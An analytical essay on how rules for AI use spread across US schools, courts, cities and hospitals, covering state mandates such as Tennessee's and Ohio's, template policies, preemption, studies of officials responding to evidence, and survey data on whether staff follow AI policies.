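Tennessee required schools to adopt AI policies more than a year before Ohio did, although WHIO, Tech & Learning and KJK all describe Ohio as the first state to do so. Tennessee's Public Chapter 550 took effect on 11 March 2024 and requires every local school board, charter school governing body and public university to adopt a policy on AI in teaching and assignments (Tennessee Department of Education, *2024 Legislative Report*, 2024). Axios's *Ohio schools must set AI policies by mid-2026* (2025) more accurately calls Ohio "one of the first".

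Tennessee also requires each charter school's governing body to send the state a report by 1 July each year (*Tenn. Code § 49-13-118*, 2024). The report must include the school's policy and describe how the governing body will enforce it in the coming school year. The state could therefore compare the schools' policies.

But Tennessee gave its schools much less time. The first report was due 112 days after the law took effect, and the state education department had issued no recommendations when K-12 Dive spoke to two districts that spring. Jonathan Criswell, superintendent of the 2,000-pupil Milan district, expected most districts to start from a model policy that the Tennessee School Boards Association was preparing to meet the law's minimum requirements. Oak Ridge, with 5,000 pupils, had been working on its own procedures since the previous autumn. A committee of teachers and administrators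 had consulted North Carolina's guidance and asked teachers about plagiarism detectors. Milan had not prepared in this way, but both districts were waiting for the association's guidance. Oak Ridge planned to ask its board to adopt a formal policy only after receiving it.

Some policies seem to come from one template. The policy of University Schools in Tennessee requires the director to report to the board on enforcement each June, and the board to approve the report before it goes to the state. Another Tennessee district's policy has the same two sentences, with a different job title. The state's rule for charter schools requires only the report to the state in July, so the June step and the board's approval probably came from a shared text. A legal reference in the University Schools policy links to the school boards association's website, which suggests that the text was the association's.

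Despite the mandate, some districts didn't finish their policies on time. Tennessee Firefly's *AI policies are still a work in progress* (2024) found many districts still finalising their plans a month before the deadline. A later Tennessee Firefly article, on a survey from spring 2025, also describes many districts as still developing policies. Some may have been late, while others may have filed a minimal policy and begun the real work afterwards, as Criswell expected to do when he said Milan might add guidance on plagiarism to its policy the following year.

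### What a deadline rewards

A mandate that checks only whether a policy exists can lead a district to adopt one without making it worthwhile to write its own. Suppose a superintendent thinks that adopting a template would take two days of staff time and bring benefits worth one day, while writing a policy for the district would take twenty days and bring benefits worth twelve. Without a mandate, she does neither, because each would take more time than its benefits are worth. Now suppose the state requires a policy, and she expects that having none would cause trouble worth five days. The template would leave her one day worse off, the district's own policy eight days and no policy five, so she adopts the template.

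Raising the penalty to a hundred days would not change her choice, because a template policy and a tailored one both avoid it. A short deadline makes a tailored policy even less likely, since staff would have to drop other work to write it. To get tailored policies, a state has to make them easier to write, for example by paying for training, or require something a template can't supply. Tennessee's requirement for an enforcement plan could work this way if someone at the state reads the plans, though a template can also include a paragraph about enforcement.

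Still, a district with new AI tools and no rules is probably better off with Ohio's model than with nothing, since the model at least requires somebody to approve a tool and check how it handles data. Lockhart approves of Ohio's requirement. He thinks the state had provided good resources for years, but nothing had pushed schools to decide one way or the other.

Local control of schools doesn't guarantee that AI guidance is written locally either. In January 2024, Education Week (2024) reported that Iowa, Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming had declined to issue guidance on AI because of their local control rules. North Dakota and Wyoming later published guidance, and both borrowed material from elsewhere.

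A common deadline also makes it harder for districts to learn from each other's results. When every district in a state adopts a rule within the same few months, none can see how it worked in neighboring districts before adopting it. Researchers can no longer use the order of adoption to tell learning from copying.

### Other ways to compel

Florida's state board of education went further than either legislature by deciding some of the content of local policies. In September 2026 it voted to make districts and charter schools add AI requirements to their internet safety policies (WLRN, *Florida approves statewide AI rules for K-12 schools and colleges*, 2026). Parents must opt in before pupils interact directly with AI teaching tools, according to Saunders's *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission* (2026). A district therefore has to collect permissions and can't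 comply just by filing a page of principles.

California's courts have a mandate much like Ohio's. A 2025 rule from the Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, required every court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on it by the end of that year. The council had already published a model policy. Unlike Ohio's statute, the rule lists things a policy must include, such as a ban on entering confidential information into public tools. A 2025 Utah law requires police agencies to have a policy on generative AI, and El Segundo's police took their disclosure clause from California's law on AI in police reports.

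Hospitals face softer pressure. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry body. Many hospitals rely on accreditation to qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, so a compliance officer may well treat the guidance as a preview of future requirements.

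Insurers can push local bodies towards a particular text by paying for it, as one in California did with Lexipol's police manuals. Departments could refuse the manuals, so this wasn't coercion. It would have been if the insurer had charged more to departments without an approved policy, or withdrawn their cover.

The best evidence on funding conditions comes from tobacco laws in states rather than cities. Shipan and Volden's *Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006) followed antismoking laws in all 50 states from 1975 to 2000. In 1992 Congress passed the Synar Amendment, which threatened to withhold federal grants for treating drug and alcohol abuse from states that didn't effectively prevent the sale of cigarettes to minors. Afterwards the odds that a state would restrict sales of loose cigarettes tripled. Shipan and Volden call their measure of the amendment a rather blunt instrument, because it only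 separates the years before 1993 from those after and could also reflect anything else that changed at that time. But state laws on smoking in restaurants and government buildings, which the amendment didn't cover, showed no significant change, which makes a general shift in attitudes to smoking a less likely explanation.

### Preemption

A higher government can also block local rules through preemption, which had by far the strongest effect in the study of smoking rules in cities.

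Congress has been arguing since 2025 about whether to override state laws on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. This funding condition discourages state rules, unlike the one in the Synar Amendment. An executive order can't by itself cancel a state law, and the order asked for a proposal that Congress could enact.

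Most of this concerns rules for companies. The order required the proposal to leave out child safety and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. Federal preemption is therefore much more likely to affect a city's law on what private employers may do with AI than its policy for its own clerks.

States also preempt local rules. Texas's 2025 AI law, in force since January 2026, overrides city and county rules on the use of AI systems. A Texas city that wanted a law on hiring algorithms would have to persuade the state legislature. It is less clear how far the clause applies to a city's instructions to its own staff, so a cautious city attorney might advise against putting them in an ordinance.

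### Do local rules bring on state action or relieve the pressure for it?

Local institutions can also influence states. Lockhart noticed that Ohio's model recommends a working group like the one Columbus already had, and joked that the state might have taken the idea from his talks. The idea may have come from elsewhere, since a state-backed coalition had recommended working groups in November 2024.

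*Bottom-Up Federalism*, by Shipan and Volden, describes two opposite ways city rules can affect state law. In a snowball effect, local rules make a state law more likely, because legislators see that the rules work or are popular, or because businesses in strict towns want the same rules for their competitors. In a pressure valve effect, local rules make a state law less likely, because the people who most wanted action already have it locally and stop lobbying.

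Across all states, the share of the population living under local smoking rules had no detectable effect on state adoption. Shipan and Volden suspected that the two effects were cancelling out, so they let the effect vary with how professional the state's legislature was, on an index of factors such as pay, staff and the length of sessions. The coefficient on local coverage then becomes

−4.54 + 14.03 × professionalism

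At the average score of about 0.2, the sum is −1.68. If local rules covered another ten percentage points of the population, the odds of a state law would then fall by 15% (exp(−0.168) = 0.85). In a state with a score of 0.5, such as Michigan, the sum is 2.48 and the same increase raises the odds by 28%. The pressure valve effect prevailed in just over half of the states.

The contrast is sharper for restaurants. Where legislators had no salary, the yearly chance of a state restriction fell from 4% with no local rules to near zero when local rules covered half the population. Where legislators earned $70,000, the chance rose from under 2% to more than 16%. The pattern was clear for restaurants and government buildings but didn't hold reliably for cigarette sales. The study counted local rules only in cities of 50,000 or more people.

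Strong advocates also mattered, though the evidence for this is weaker. Local rules tended to make a state law more likely in states where health organisations were among the ten most influential lobbies, and less likely in states where health organisations weren't in the top twenty.

For AI, the pressure valve could leave small places worse off. Large cities and districts have the staff to write policies and the residents most likely to demand them. Once they have acted, a part-time legislature may conclude that localities are handling the issue, though most townships have done nothing. Rules for a local body's own staff also lack one of the forces behind a snowball, since no business loses customers when a town clerk has to check a chatbot's work. Pressure on the state to adopt such rules would have to come from learning or from organised groups such as parents and unions. Ohio's legislature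 acted when many districts still had no policy, so we can learn little about either effect from Ohio.

### Two towns and one rule

Rules that bind businesses make places compete for firms. Two neighbouring towns, Easton and Weston, might each consider a strict rule on how local firms use AI. The rule is worth 3 to a town's residents. If only one town adopts it, some firms leave and that town loses 5. The other town gains only 2, because some of those firms move further away or close. In each cell below, Easton's result comes first.

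| | Weston strict | Weston lax |
|---|---|---|
| Easton strict | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| Easton lax | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

Easton does better by matching Weston. If Weston is strict, Easton gets 3 by being strict and 2 by being lax. If Weston is lax, Easton gets 0 by being lax and −2 by being strict. Both towns would prefer that both be strict, but if both are lax they can stay that way indefinitely, because either would do worse by becoming strict alone.

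If Easton thinks Weston will be strict with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p − 2(1 − p) from being strict and 2p from being lax. Being strict is therefore better only if Easton thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that Weston will be strict too.

A state rule solves the problem by making both towns strict, so each gets 3. If the state instead bars local rules, both stay at 0. Easton could also solve the problem alone by passing a rule that takes effect only when Weston passes one. Easton then risks nothing, and Weston no longer has a reason to wait.

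All this depends on how much a lax town can gain from a strict neighbour. If Easton and Weston could each gain 4 by staying lax while the other was strict, each would prefer to stay lax whatever the other did. The towns would then find it hard to keep promises to each other, and only an outside authority or a binding agreement would help.

For rules on a town's own staff, the loss of 5 nearly disappears, because firms don't move to avoid a clause about checking official letters. Strictness is then worth about 3 whatever the neighbour does, so competition probably explains little about most local AI policies. Schools may be a partial exception where parents can choose between districts, but competition could make their rules stricter or looser, since some families want AI in class and others would move a child to avoid it.

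### Hiring software and data centres

New York City's Local Law 144 binds private firms. Employers and employment agencies may not use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs in the city unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. They must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city began enforcement in July 2023.

Firms have had little need to leave New York. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law or may have concluded that it doesn't apply. Because the law is so easy to avoid, it costs firms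 little and is a weak test of whether strict rules drive business away. New York can also risk strict rules more easily than most places. In the smoking study, the fear of losing business to neighbours disappeared in larger cities, and few employers can give up doing business in a city of eight million people.

Data centres are the stronger case, because they bring in a lot of money and their owners can build elsewhere. Virginia has the largest concentration of them in the world. The state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, reported in 2024 that data centres supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue in five localities with mature markets. A county at the top of that range has a strong reason to avoid deterring developers, and its neighbours can see how much revenue a welcoming zoning code might bring them.

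Yet residents also object to the noise, the power lines and the loss of land, which can lead places to compete to keep data centres out. In March 2025 Loudoun County, the centre of the Virginia industry, stopped allowing data centres as of right, so county supervisors now vote on new proposals. When one place tightens its rules, developers look at the next, and a town that doesn't want them has more reason to tighten its own. Strict rules would then spread because towns fear getting the unwanted buildings, whereas with restaurants, towns held back because their neighbours' rules were lax. Whether towns try to attract data centres or keep them out probably depends on whether residents notice the tax revenue or the noise first.

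### When strict rules get cheaper

Purchasing rules can also work better when more places adopt them. Suppose a software firm needs 30 hours to answer a town's detailed questions about bias and data, but a contract with one small town justifies only 10 hours of that work. The firm will ignore a single town's questionnaire. If four towns use the same form, one set of answers can win contracts that justify 40 hours, so the firm will fill it in. Each additional town gives the firm more reason to answer, so a strict rule that would have left the first town without a supplier would cause the tenth almost no difficulty.

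The GovAI Coalition's shared forms work on this principle. Starting is difficult because the first few towns bear the burden of asking without knowing whether others will join. A coalition helps because its members can commit together, much as Easton could with its conditional rule. A state that required every agency to use one form would achieve the same result at once. The savings come from sharing a form, however, whether or not its questions are the right ones. Once hundreds of agencies and their vendors have settled on a form, a town with a better one faces the same problem as the first town, because no company has a reason to answer its questions.

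## Do local officials act on evidence when they get it?

A town that finds a better AI form or clause helps other towns only if their officials respond to evidence that it works. *How Do Public Officials Learn About Policy?* points out that governments run by the same party, for example, may try the same policy independently, so adoption records can't show whether officials respond to evidence. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who receives the evidence. The best experiments with local officials concern preschools, tax letters and zoning, but the officials resemble those who now write AI rules.

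### What a research finding is worth to a mayor

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Brazilian mayors have a good deal of power over local policy. The researchers could reach officials through the conferences of the National Confederation of Municipalities, which thousands of them attend. More than 80% of municipalities belong to this non-partisan association.

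At 14 of these conferences in 2017 and 2018, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, each filled in a questionnaire alone on a tablet. On average, they guessed that an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality by 0.42 standard deviations, about twice what a Brazilian pupil gains from an extra year of high school. The tablet then offered the result of a real trial, showing only its sample size and whether it took place in Colombia, Jamaica, Michigan or the United States as a whole.

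Each official had 100 tickets for a draw to win a trip to the United States, and named the most they would give up to see the result. A computer then picked a number of tickets at random, which was zero for 80 to 90% of participants. If the number was no higher than the official's limit, the official gave up that many tickets and saw the result. Officials therefore did best by naming their true limit. An official who valued the result at 40 tickets but named 60 might have to give up 55, and one who valued it at 40 but named 20 might miss it when the number was 30.

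Officials offered an average of 45 tickets for a study, and 99% offered at least something. Hjort and colleagues let some participants trade tickets for gift cards, and the trades suggested that 45 tickets were worth about $36, less than 1% of a mayor's monthly pay. Officials offered about 9% more for large studies than for small ones, but no more for studies from Colombia and Jamaica than for U.S. ones.

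Most officials also changed their minds. On average, the estimates before and after seeing a result fitted this formula:

new estimate = 0.68 × old estimate + 0.32 × study's result

An official who expected an effect of 0.4 and read about a trial that found 0.1 would move to about 0.3. Larger studies moved officials further, though probably not as far as a careful statistician would advise. The large studies also reported smaller effects, which officials may have found more believable, but the pattern held at conferences where the researchers reported smaller effects for the small studies too.

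Officials varied widely around the average. About 28% didn't change their estimate, and 15% moved away from the study's result. Rounding explains some of this, because the tablet accepted estimates only in steps of 0.1. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials gave extra weight to results that confirmed what they already thought.

### Forty-five minutes on tax letters

The second experiment tested whether evidence changes policy as well as opinions. It covered 1,818 mayors, from municipalities of 5,000 to 100,000 people, who attended the confederation's convention in Brasília in late 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind residents to pay their taxes. A local instructor showed an example letter and described what trials had found. In one trial, in Peru, a simple reminder raised compliance by 10%. Mayors left with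 a printed summary.

Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities and reached at least one official in 81% of them. In the uninvited group, 32% of municipalities sent reminders of some kind. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points.

Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, and those who came may have been keener on tax collection to begin with. The researchers therefore compared everyone they had invited with everyone they hadn't, then scaled up the difference to allow for the invited mayors who stayed away. The estimated gain of 10.3 points from attending corresponds to about 4 points from being invited (10.3 × 0.379 = 3.9). The standard error on the 10.3-point estimate is 5.3 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a gain of about 21 points.

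Other results make a real effect more likely. Mayors and their tax officials both gave more accurate estimates of what the letters achieve, which suggests that mayors passed the information on to their staff. The session had no effect on online purchasing, an unrelated practice that the interviewers also asked about.

Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that they made it easy for mayors to act. The letters are cheap, simple to send and not obviously controversial. Mayors had said beforehand that they wanted more tax revenue, and a town can see in its accounts whether the money came in. The invitation came from Columbia, Harvard and an association that mayors trusted. It is much harder to persuade officials to adopt most AI rules. Checking every AI-written letter, for example, takes staff time each day, and residents never see the mistakes it prevents.

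Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that the confederation would have achieved as much by recommending the letters without mentioning any trials. If so, the 10 points reflect trust in the confederation rather than in the research, and the confederation could spread an untested policy just as well. School boards associations and city networks are trusted too, and they already hand out AI templates without trial results.

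### What American cities kept

The Brazilian mayors heard about trials done elsewhere, whereas *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) looked at what cities do after running trials themselves. Between 2015 and 2019 the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a group that applies psychology to public services, helped 30 American cities run 73 randomised trials of letters, emails and similar messages. In one, some people with unpaid traffic fines got the usual notice and others got a simpler one. City staff helped write each new version and cleared it with lawyers before the trial, and afterwards they received a short, non-technical report.

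Starting in March 2021, the researchers asked all 67 departments involved whether they had used any of the tested versions since the trials. Departments had done so after 20 of the 73 trials (27%).

The strength of the evidence made little difference to which messages departments kept. They kept 25% of those with no effect or a negative one, 25% of those with a positive but statistically uncertain effect, and 30% of those with a clear positive effect. They kept 17% of the third with the smallest effects and 38% of the third with the largest, but chance could account for that gap.

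Whether the city already sent a similar message mattered far more. Departments kept the tested message 67% of the time when it was a new version of one the city already sent, but 12% of the time when the city had sent nothing similar before. This 55-point gap was five times as large as 118 forecasters, most of them researchers, had predicted. It was just as large between trials in the same city.

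The published percentages and totals also imply how the two factors combined:

| | Clear success in the trial | No clear success |
|---|---|---|
| City already sent the message | kept 9 of 10 | kept 5 of 11 |
| Message was new | kept 1 of 23 | kept 5 of 29 |

Where a routine existed, officials seem to have followed the evidence fairly closely, but this is suggestive at best. That row has only 21 trials, and chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 6% of the time. The other row is clearer, since cities let 22 of 23 successful new messages lapse, including two that had raised the response by more than 20 points.

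DellaVigna and colleagues put this down to organisational inertia. A department has to decide whether to send a message at all and then what to say in it. A yearly tax notice goes out anyway, so improving it takes only an edit. A message created for a trial stops when the trial ends, unless somebody restarts it. When cities dropped a new message, they almost always sent nothing in its place. Printing costs don't explain the gap, which was about the same for emails as for paper.

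City officials gave a similar account. The researchers surveyed staff responsible for 25 trials in which a useful message had lapsed, along with 45 officials from elsewhere, and asked how much each of seven kinds of help would matter. Officials thought it would matter most for senior decision-makers to make the work a priority, and that stronger evidence and reminders would matter least. One said that if managers don't expect staff to do evaluation, "it falls off their priority list".

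Because of this inertia, residents missed out on much of the possible benefit. If cities had kept every version with a positive effect, the outcomes they cared about would have improved by 2.70 percentage points on average, assuming the effects lasted. The versions they kept improved those outcomes by 0.89 points.

Rewording a clause in a data policy that staff already read every year is like editing an existing letter, so there is a decent chance that officials will act on evidence in its favour. Starting a monthly check on a sample of AI-written letters is like sending a new message, and the check could easily lapse even in the city that showed it worked. The comparison isn't exact, because a written rule stays in force until somebody changes it, so inertia could also keep a bad clause in place.

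### Success, cost and party

*States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden 2006) found that American states were more likely to follow states whose children's health insurance programmes worked, though it also found limits to this. The study covers changes states made between 1998 and 2001. It counts a match when one state adopts a feature, such as a fee for patients or a waiting period, that another state had the year before.

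Success in other states had more influence on changes that cut a programme's costs than on changes that raised them, and more when legislatures made the change than when administrative agencies did. If both findings also hold for towns, they are discouraging for AI rules, because human review and tool vetting add costs, and managers and IT departments write many local AI policies without much involvement from elected councils.

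The method also has a known flaw. Gilardi and Füglister (2008) stress in *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States* that it records only growing similarity, since nobody can observe influence directly. Boehmke's *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* shows how this can mislead. If 40 states already charge patients a fee and another introduces one to save money, without looking at any of them, the method records 40 matches. Boehmke proposes counting only pairs in which the follower still had something to copy. The flaw doesn't obviously explain why successful states attracted more followers than failing ones, unless the successful states also tended to move early.

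Partisanship may also keep officials from acting on evidence. In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, Butler, Volden and colleagues (2015) ran survey experiments with local policymakers across the United States. Officials read short descriptions of what another community had done about commercial zoning or home foreclosures. All the policies were left-leaning, in that they involved government intervention. The researchers varied whether the description called the policy a success or a failure, and whether it attributed the policy to Republicans or Democrats, then asked whether the official wanted to learn more.

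Conservative officials were less interested than liberal ones. But when they read that the policy had succeeded, or that Republicans had tried it, they became as interested as liberals who had read neither. About two thirds of these conservatives wanted to know more.

This is encouraging, within limits. Ticking a box to hear more doesn't commit an official to anything, and the experiment didn't track how officials later voted. Officials who are interested in a policy because Republicans tried it are also emulating more than learning. Party may matter more in bigger political fights. Gilardi (2010) found that in 18 wealthy countries, governments of different leanings responded differently to evidence about the effects of cutting unemployment benefits. Views on local AI rules haven't split as neatly by party. For example, a conservative parents' group and the National Parents Union ask for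 much the same consent clause.

### What is there to learn from on AI rules?

Evidence on the effects of AI rules is harder for officials to find than the evidence presented to the mayors in Brasília, whose instructor could draw on six studies of one kind of letter. Researchers have mostly counted local AI policies or compared their wording. The check on New York City's hiring law covered only whether employers had published their audits, not whether the audits made hiring fairer. Hospitals that test predictive software for accuracy get useful information about the software, but they don't learn whether their approval rule is any good.

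Some of the closest evidence on how people respond to AI rules comes from classrooms. Mehreen and colleagues interviewed people about nine rules that recur in university policies. They asked each person to pick three or four that seemed relevant, confusing or hard to follow, and to describe how they dealt with them.

Disclosure came up most often, with 12 of the 20 students and 13 of the 20 instructors mentioning it. Students found a short statement the easiest way to acknowledge AI, but several instructors complained that one sentence can cover almost any kind of use, acceptable or not. Attitudes in the course also mattered. One student pretended to have written everything without AI and expected to be marked down for admitting to using it. Another, whose instructor welcomed AI and asked only for a citation, treated citing it as routine.

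Unexpectedly, rules that require permission led one student to avoid asking, for fear of learning that AI was forbidden while everyone else kept using it. An instructor thought individual approval was impractical in a class of 200. The rule that holds students responsible for errors was better received, and five students said they already checked what AI produced. Hardly anyone chose to discuss the rule against sharing confidential data.

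Similar things could happen in a town hall. A clerk who thinks her manager regards AI as laziness has a reason to leave her use of it out of a disclosure log, and a rule that every new tool needs approval may teach staff not to ask. These are guesses, because clerks, unlike students, aren't graded on their work and may be handling someone's benefits claim.

The evidence that wording changes behaviour is also weaker than it sounds. Mehreen and colleagues relied on people's own accounts of what they did, and did not assign the rules at random. Stricter instructors probably choose stricter wording, so a student who hides AI use may be reacting to the instructor rather than the wording. Sixteen of the 20 students were undergraduates, and all 20 had volunteered to talk about AI.

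A city could test the wording of its AI rules by telling half its departments that undisclosed AI use is misconduct and the other half that staff are responsible for any errors in what they send. It could then compare how much AI use each half reports and how many errors get through.

The difficulty is collecting a large enough sample. Suppose 4% of AI-assisted letters contain a false statement and a duty to review them cuts that to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a city would need to check about 1,140 letters written with the duty in place and another 1,140 written without it. It would need more if it assigned the rules by department, because letters from one office tend to share the same faults. A large city could collect that many letters fairly quickly, but a borough with four employees might never manage it. Several dozen boroughs could do it together if an association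 organised the trial and pooled the counts.

Tool vetting is even harder to evaluate because the harms it should prevent, such as a vendor leaking pupils' records, are rare, and a town that rejects a product never finds out what the product would have done. The most practical evidence may be a shared record of which tools went wrong and which towns had approved them.

### Unwilling officials, missing evidence or missing staff?

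Officials' unwillingness to use evidence looks like the weakest of the three explanations, though it has some support. More than a quarter of the officials in the first Brazilian experiment ignored the study they were shown, and most of the mayors invited to the session in the second never came. American officials ranked stronger evidence near the bottom of the things that would help them. But some of the absent mayors never received the invitation, because the confederation had the wrong contact details. Nearly all the Brazilian officials offered to give up something of value to see a result, and conservative Americans grew curious about liberal policies once they heard that these worked. Small governments in Pennsylvania said they wanted to hear what their neighbours were doing.

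The argument for blaming a lack of evidence is that officials respond to results when somebody presents them. The Brazilian municipalities were small, averaging about 21,000 people, and a single session seems to have changed what some of them did. A council choosing between two disclosure clauses can rarely get a comparable briefing. The main objection comes from the American trials, where cities had excellent evidence about their own residents and still dropped 23 of their 33 clear successes.

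In those lapses, the cities mostly lacked somebody whose job included carrying on, rather than staff in general, although officials did rate extra help and training above stronger evidence. Larger cities kept only slightly more of what they tested than smaller ones (32% against 22%). Departments that still employed the person who had worked on the trial kept more than those that didn't (33% against 19%), but either gap could be due to chance. All the cities had enough staff to run a trial in the first place, however, and in an office of four people there may be no difference between having too few staff and having nobody assigned.

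For AI rules, missing evidence is probably the bigger obstacle at the moment, because officials can't act on results that nobody has measured, however willing or well staffed they are. If trials of disclosure or review clauses do appear, routine is likely to become the obstacle, particularly when a clause would require a town to start doing something new. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and found signs that the session worked better in municipalities that already sent tax letters, though another reading fits the data about as well. An association with a tested clause would therefore do better to add the clause to a form or yearly training course that towns already use than to send them the study.

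## Do written AI rules change what staff do?

An institution can have a written AI rule that is sensible, well tested and part of the yearly training, yet does not change what staff do. This is called symbolic adoption. The idea comes from the sociology of organisations, which also gives reasons to expect it more often with copied rules.

### Rules for show

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan tried to explain why schools, hospitals and government agencies keep formal rules and offices that have little to do with their daily work. These organisations depend on funders, accreditors, courts and the public, who can't easily judge the work itself and look instead for the structures that a proper organisation is supposed to have. Adopting those structures brings trust and money whether or not they improve the work. If following them closely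 would get in the way, the organisation keeps them separate from what staff do, which sociologists call decoupling. Managers then avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap, and rely on the good faith of their staff.

A school district could easily adopt an AI policy without checking whether teachers follow it. Posting principles and naming a committee reassures parents immediately. A monthly check on how teachers use chatbots would take staff time and might turn up something embarrassing, so the district has little reason to run one. This can happen without cynicism, since the superintendent may sincerely believe that teachers follow the policy.

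Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), asked why organisations in one field, such as a country's hospitals, grow more alike. They described three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from governments and funders. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because an organisation that doesn't know what works tends to imitate one that looks successful. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members train in the same places and join the same associations. Coercive and mimetic pressure correspond closely to coercion and emulation in research on policy diffusion. Normative pressure has no exact counterpart, since a city lawyer who uses her association's template may have learned something from it or may only be following her profession's custom. Organisations can grow alike under any of these pressures without getting better at their work.

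A copied AI rule seems less likely to change what staff do than one a town writes itself. A council that adopts a rule to look responsible has what it wanted once the vote is over. Staff had no part in writing the rule, so perhaps nobody has worked out how it fits into their daily work. The text may also assign duties to posts that a small town doesn't have. But these are predictions, not findings about AI rules. A town can ignore a policy it wrote itself, and one that saves three weeks by copying could use that time to train staff.

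A rule that exists only on paper can also be enforced later. Memon and colleagues point out that organisations often follow guidance that has no legal force, adjusting their behaviour before anyone enforces it, and that such guidance sometimes becomes law. The U.S. Justice Department, for example, made a set of web accessibility guidelines a requirement under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act, which covers state and local governments. Reviving an unused AI policy takes much less. A new manager can begin to apply it, a union can cite it in a grievance, and a plaintiff's lawyer can ask why a department broke its own rule. But late enforcement can be selective. If everyone in an office ignores a duty to disclose AI use, a manager can hold it against whichever employee she already wants to discipline.

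### Do staff know the rules?

Staff can't deliberately follow a rule they haven't heard of. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, asked workers in 47 countries whether their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Of those workers, 41% said it had a policy guiding use, 6% said it banned the technology, 34% said it had no policy, and 19% didn't know. Similarly, 15 to 20% of American state and local employees couldn't say whether their organisation regulated AI. The 47-country survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, so its answers are nearly two years old.

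American public servants may be less sure whether their organisation has a formal AI policy. In a recent survey cited by Coates' Canons, more than one in three didn't clearly know, and fewer than half had clear direction from their leaders. The post also says that 72% of public sector workers use AI at work, but this seems to misread the survey. In Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026*, which Google sponsored, the 72% refers only to the 76% of American public servants who use AI in their private lives. That makes about 55% of all public servants, plus any who use AI only at work. The survey covered only about 300 people in each of ten countries, according to Public First's *Methodology*, so chance could shift an American figure by about six points.

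The contrast between having rules and passing them on is sharpest in schools. In early 2026, 79% of the districts that answered CoSN's survey had some guidelines on generative AI, but only 18% of the teachers Gallup polled at about the same time had received formal guidance from administrators. The two surveys reached different schools, and a teacher may not count a paragraph in the handbook as guidance, but the gap is wide enough that many of the rules probably never reached the classroom. In a 2026 Common Sense Media survey of 1,017 teenagers, cited by Memon and colleagues, 70% used AI for schoolwork and 35% didn't understand their school's rules about it.

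### Breaking rules that staff know about

Gillespie and colleagues also found that 48% of employees had put sensitive company information into public AI tools. About 34% did so at least sometimes, and the rest of that group only rarely. They then compared such behaviour, including uploading copyrighted material, across workers who described their employer's policy differently.

| What the worker says about the employer | Share admitting such behaviour |
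|---|---|
| It bans generative AI | 67% |
| It has a policy guiding use | 56% |
| Don't know | 38% |
| It has no policy | 33% |

Gillespie and colleagues found more leaks among staff whose workplace has an AI policy, but this doesn't show that policies cause leaks. Employers whose staff use AI heavily are probably more likely to write a policy, and heavy users have more chances to break one. Suppose that in workplaces with heavy AI use, 70% of staff leak something when there is no policy and 65% when there is one, and that in workplaces with light use, the figures are 25% and 20%. The policy then reduces the share of staff who leak by five points in both. But if 80% of staff with a policy work in heavy-use workplaces, compared with 20% of staff without one, the overall figures are 56% with a policy and 34% without, almost exactly what the study found. Workers who have read a policy may also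 be better at recognising sensitive material, and so more likely to report uploading it.

Bans may also backfire because they remove approved tools while staff still have the same work to do. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, a study of physicians' written answers, found that physicians used unauthorised tools mainly to make up for the lack of approved ones. Public First found a similar pattern in organisations that give staff little access to AI tools, where 64% of enthusiastic users used personal logins and 70% used AI for work without their manager's knowledge. An employer that wants staff to keep records out of public chatbots may therefore achieve more by buying a secure chatbot than by tightening the wording of its policy.

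### Hospitals that test their software

Survey answers about one's own misconduct are a weak measure of compliance. Hospitals offer a somewhat better one, because a duty to test predictive software should produce tests that can be counted. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) is the source of ONC's finding that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI had checked at least some models for accuracy, and it also reports how thorough the checks were. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey asks about tests on the hospital's own data.

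| Type of check, 2024 | All or most models | Some or few | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitoring after introduction | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Nearly all the hospitals that didn't report doing checks answered "don't know", and hardly any said they did none. The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, so if that person doesn't know whether the hospital tests for bias, testing is probably not routine there.

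About 97% of hospitals had made someone accountable for evaluating predictive AI, but 57% checked all or most of their models for bias. This looks like the gap between structure and practice that Meyer and Rowan described, though it is narrowing. The share checking for bias was up from 44% in 2023, when 63% checked for accuracy. If hospitals had assigned this responsibility purely for show, we wouldn't expect bias checks to increase this quickly. The figures are self-reported, however, and small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test their models.

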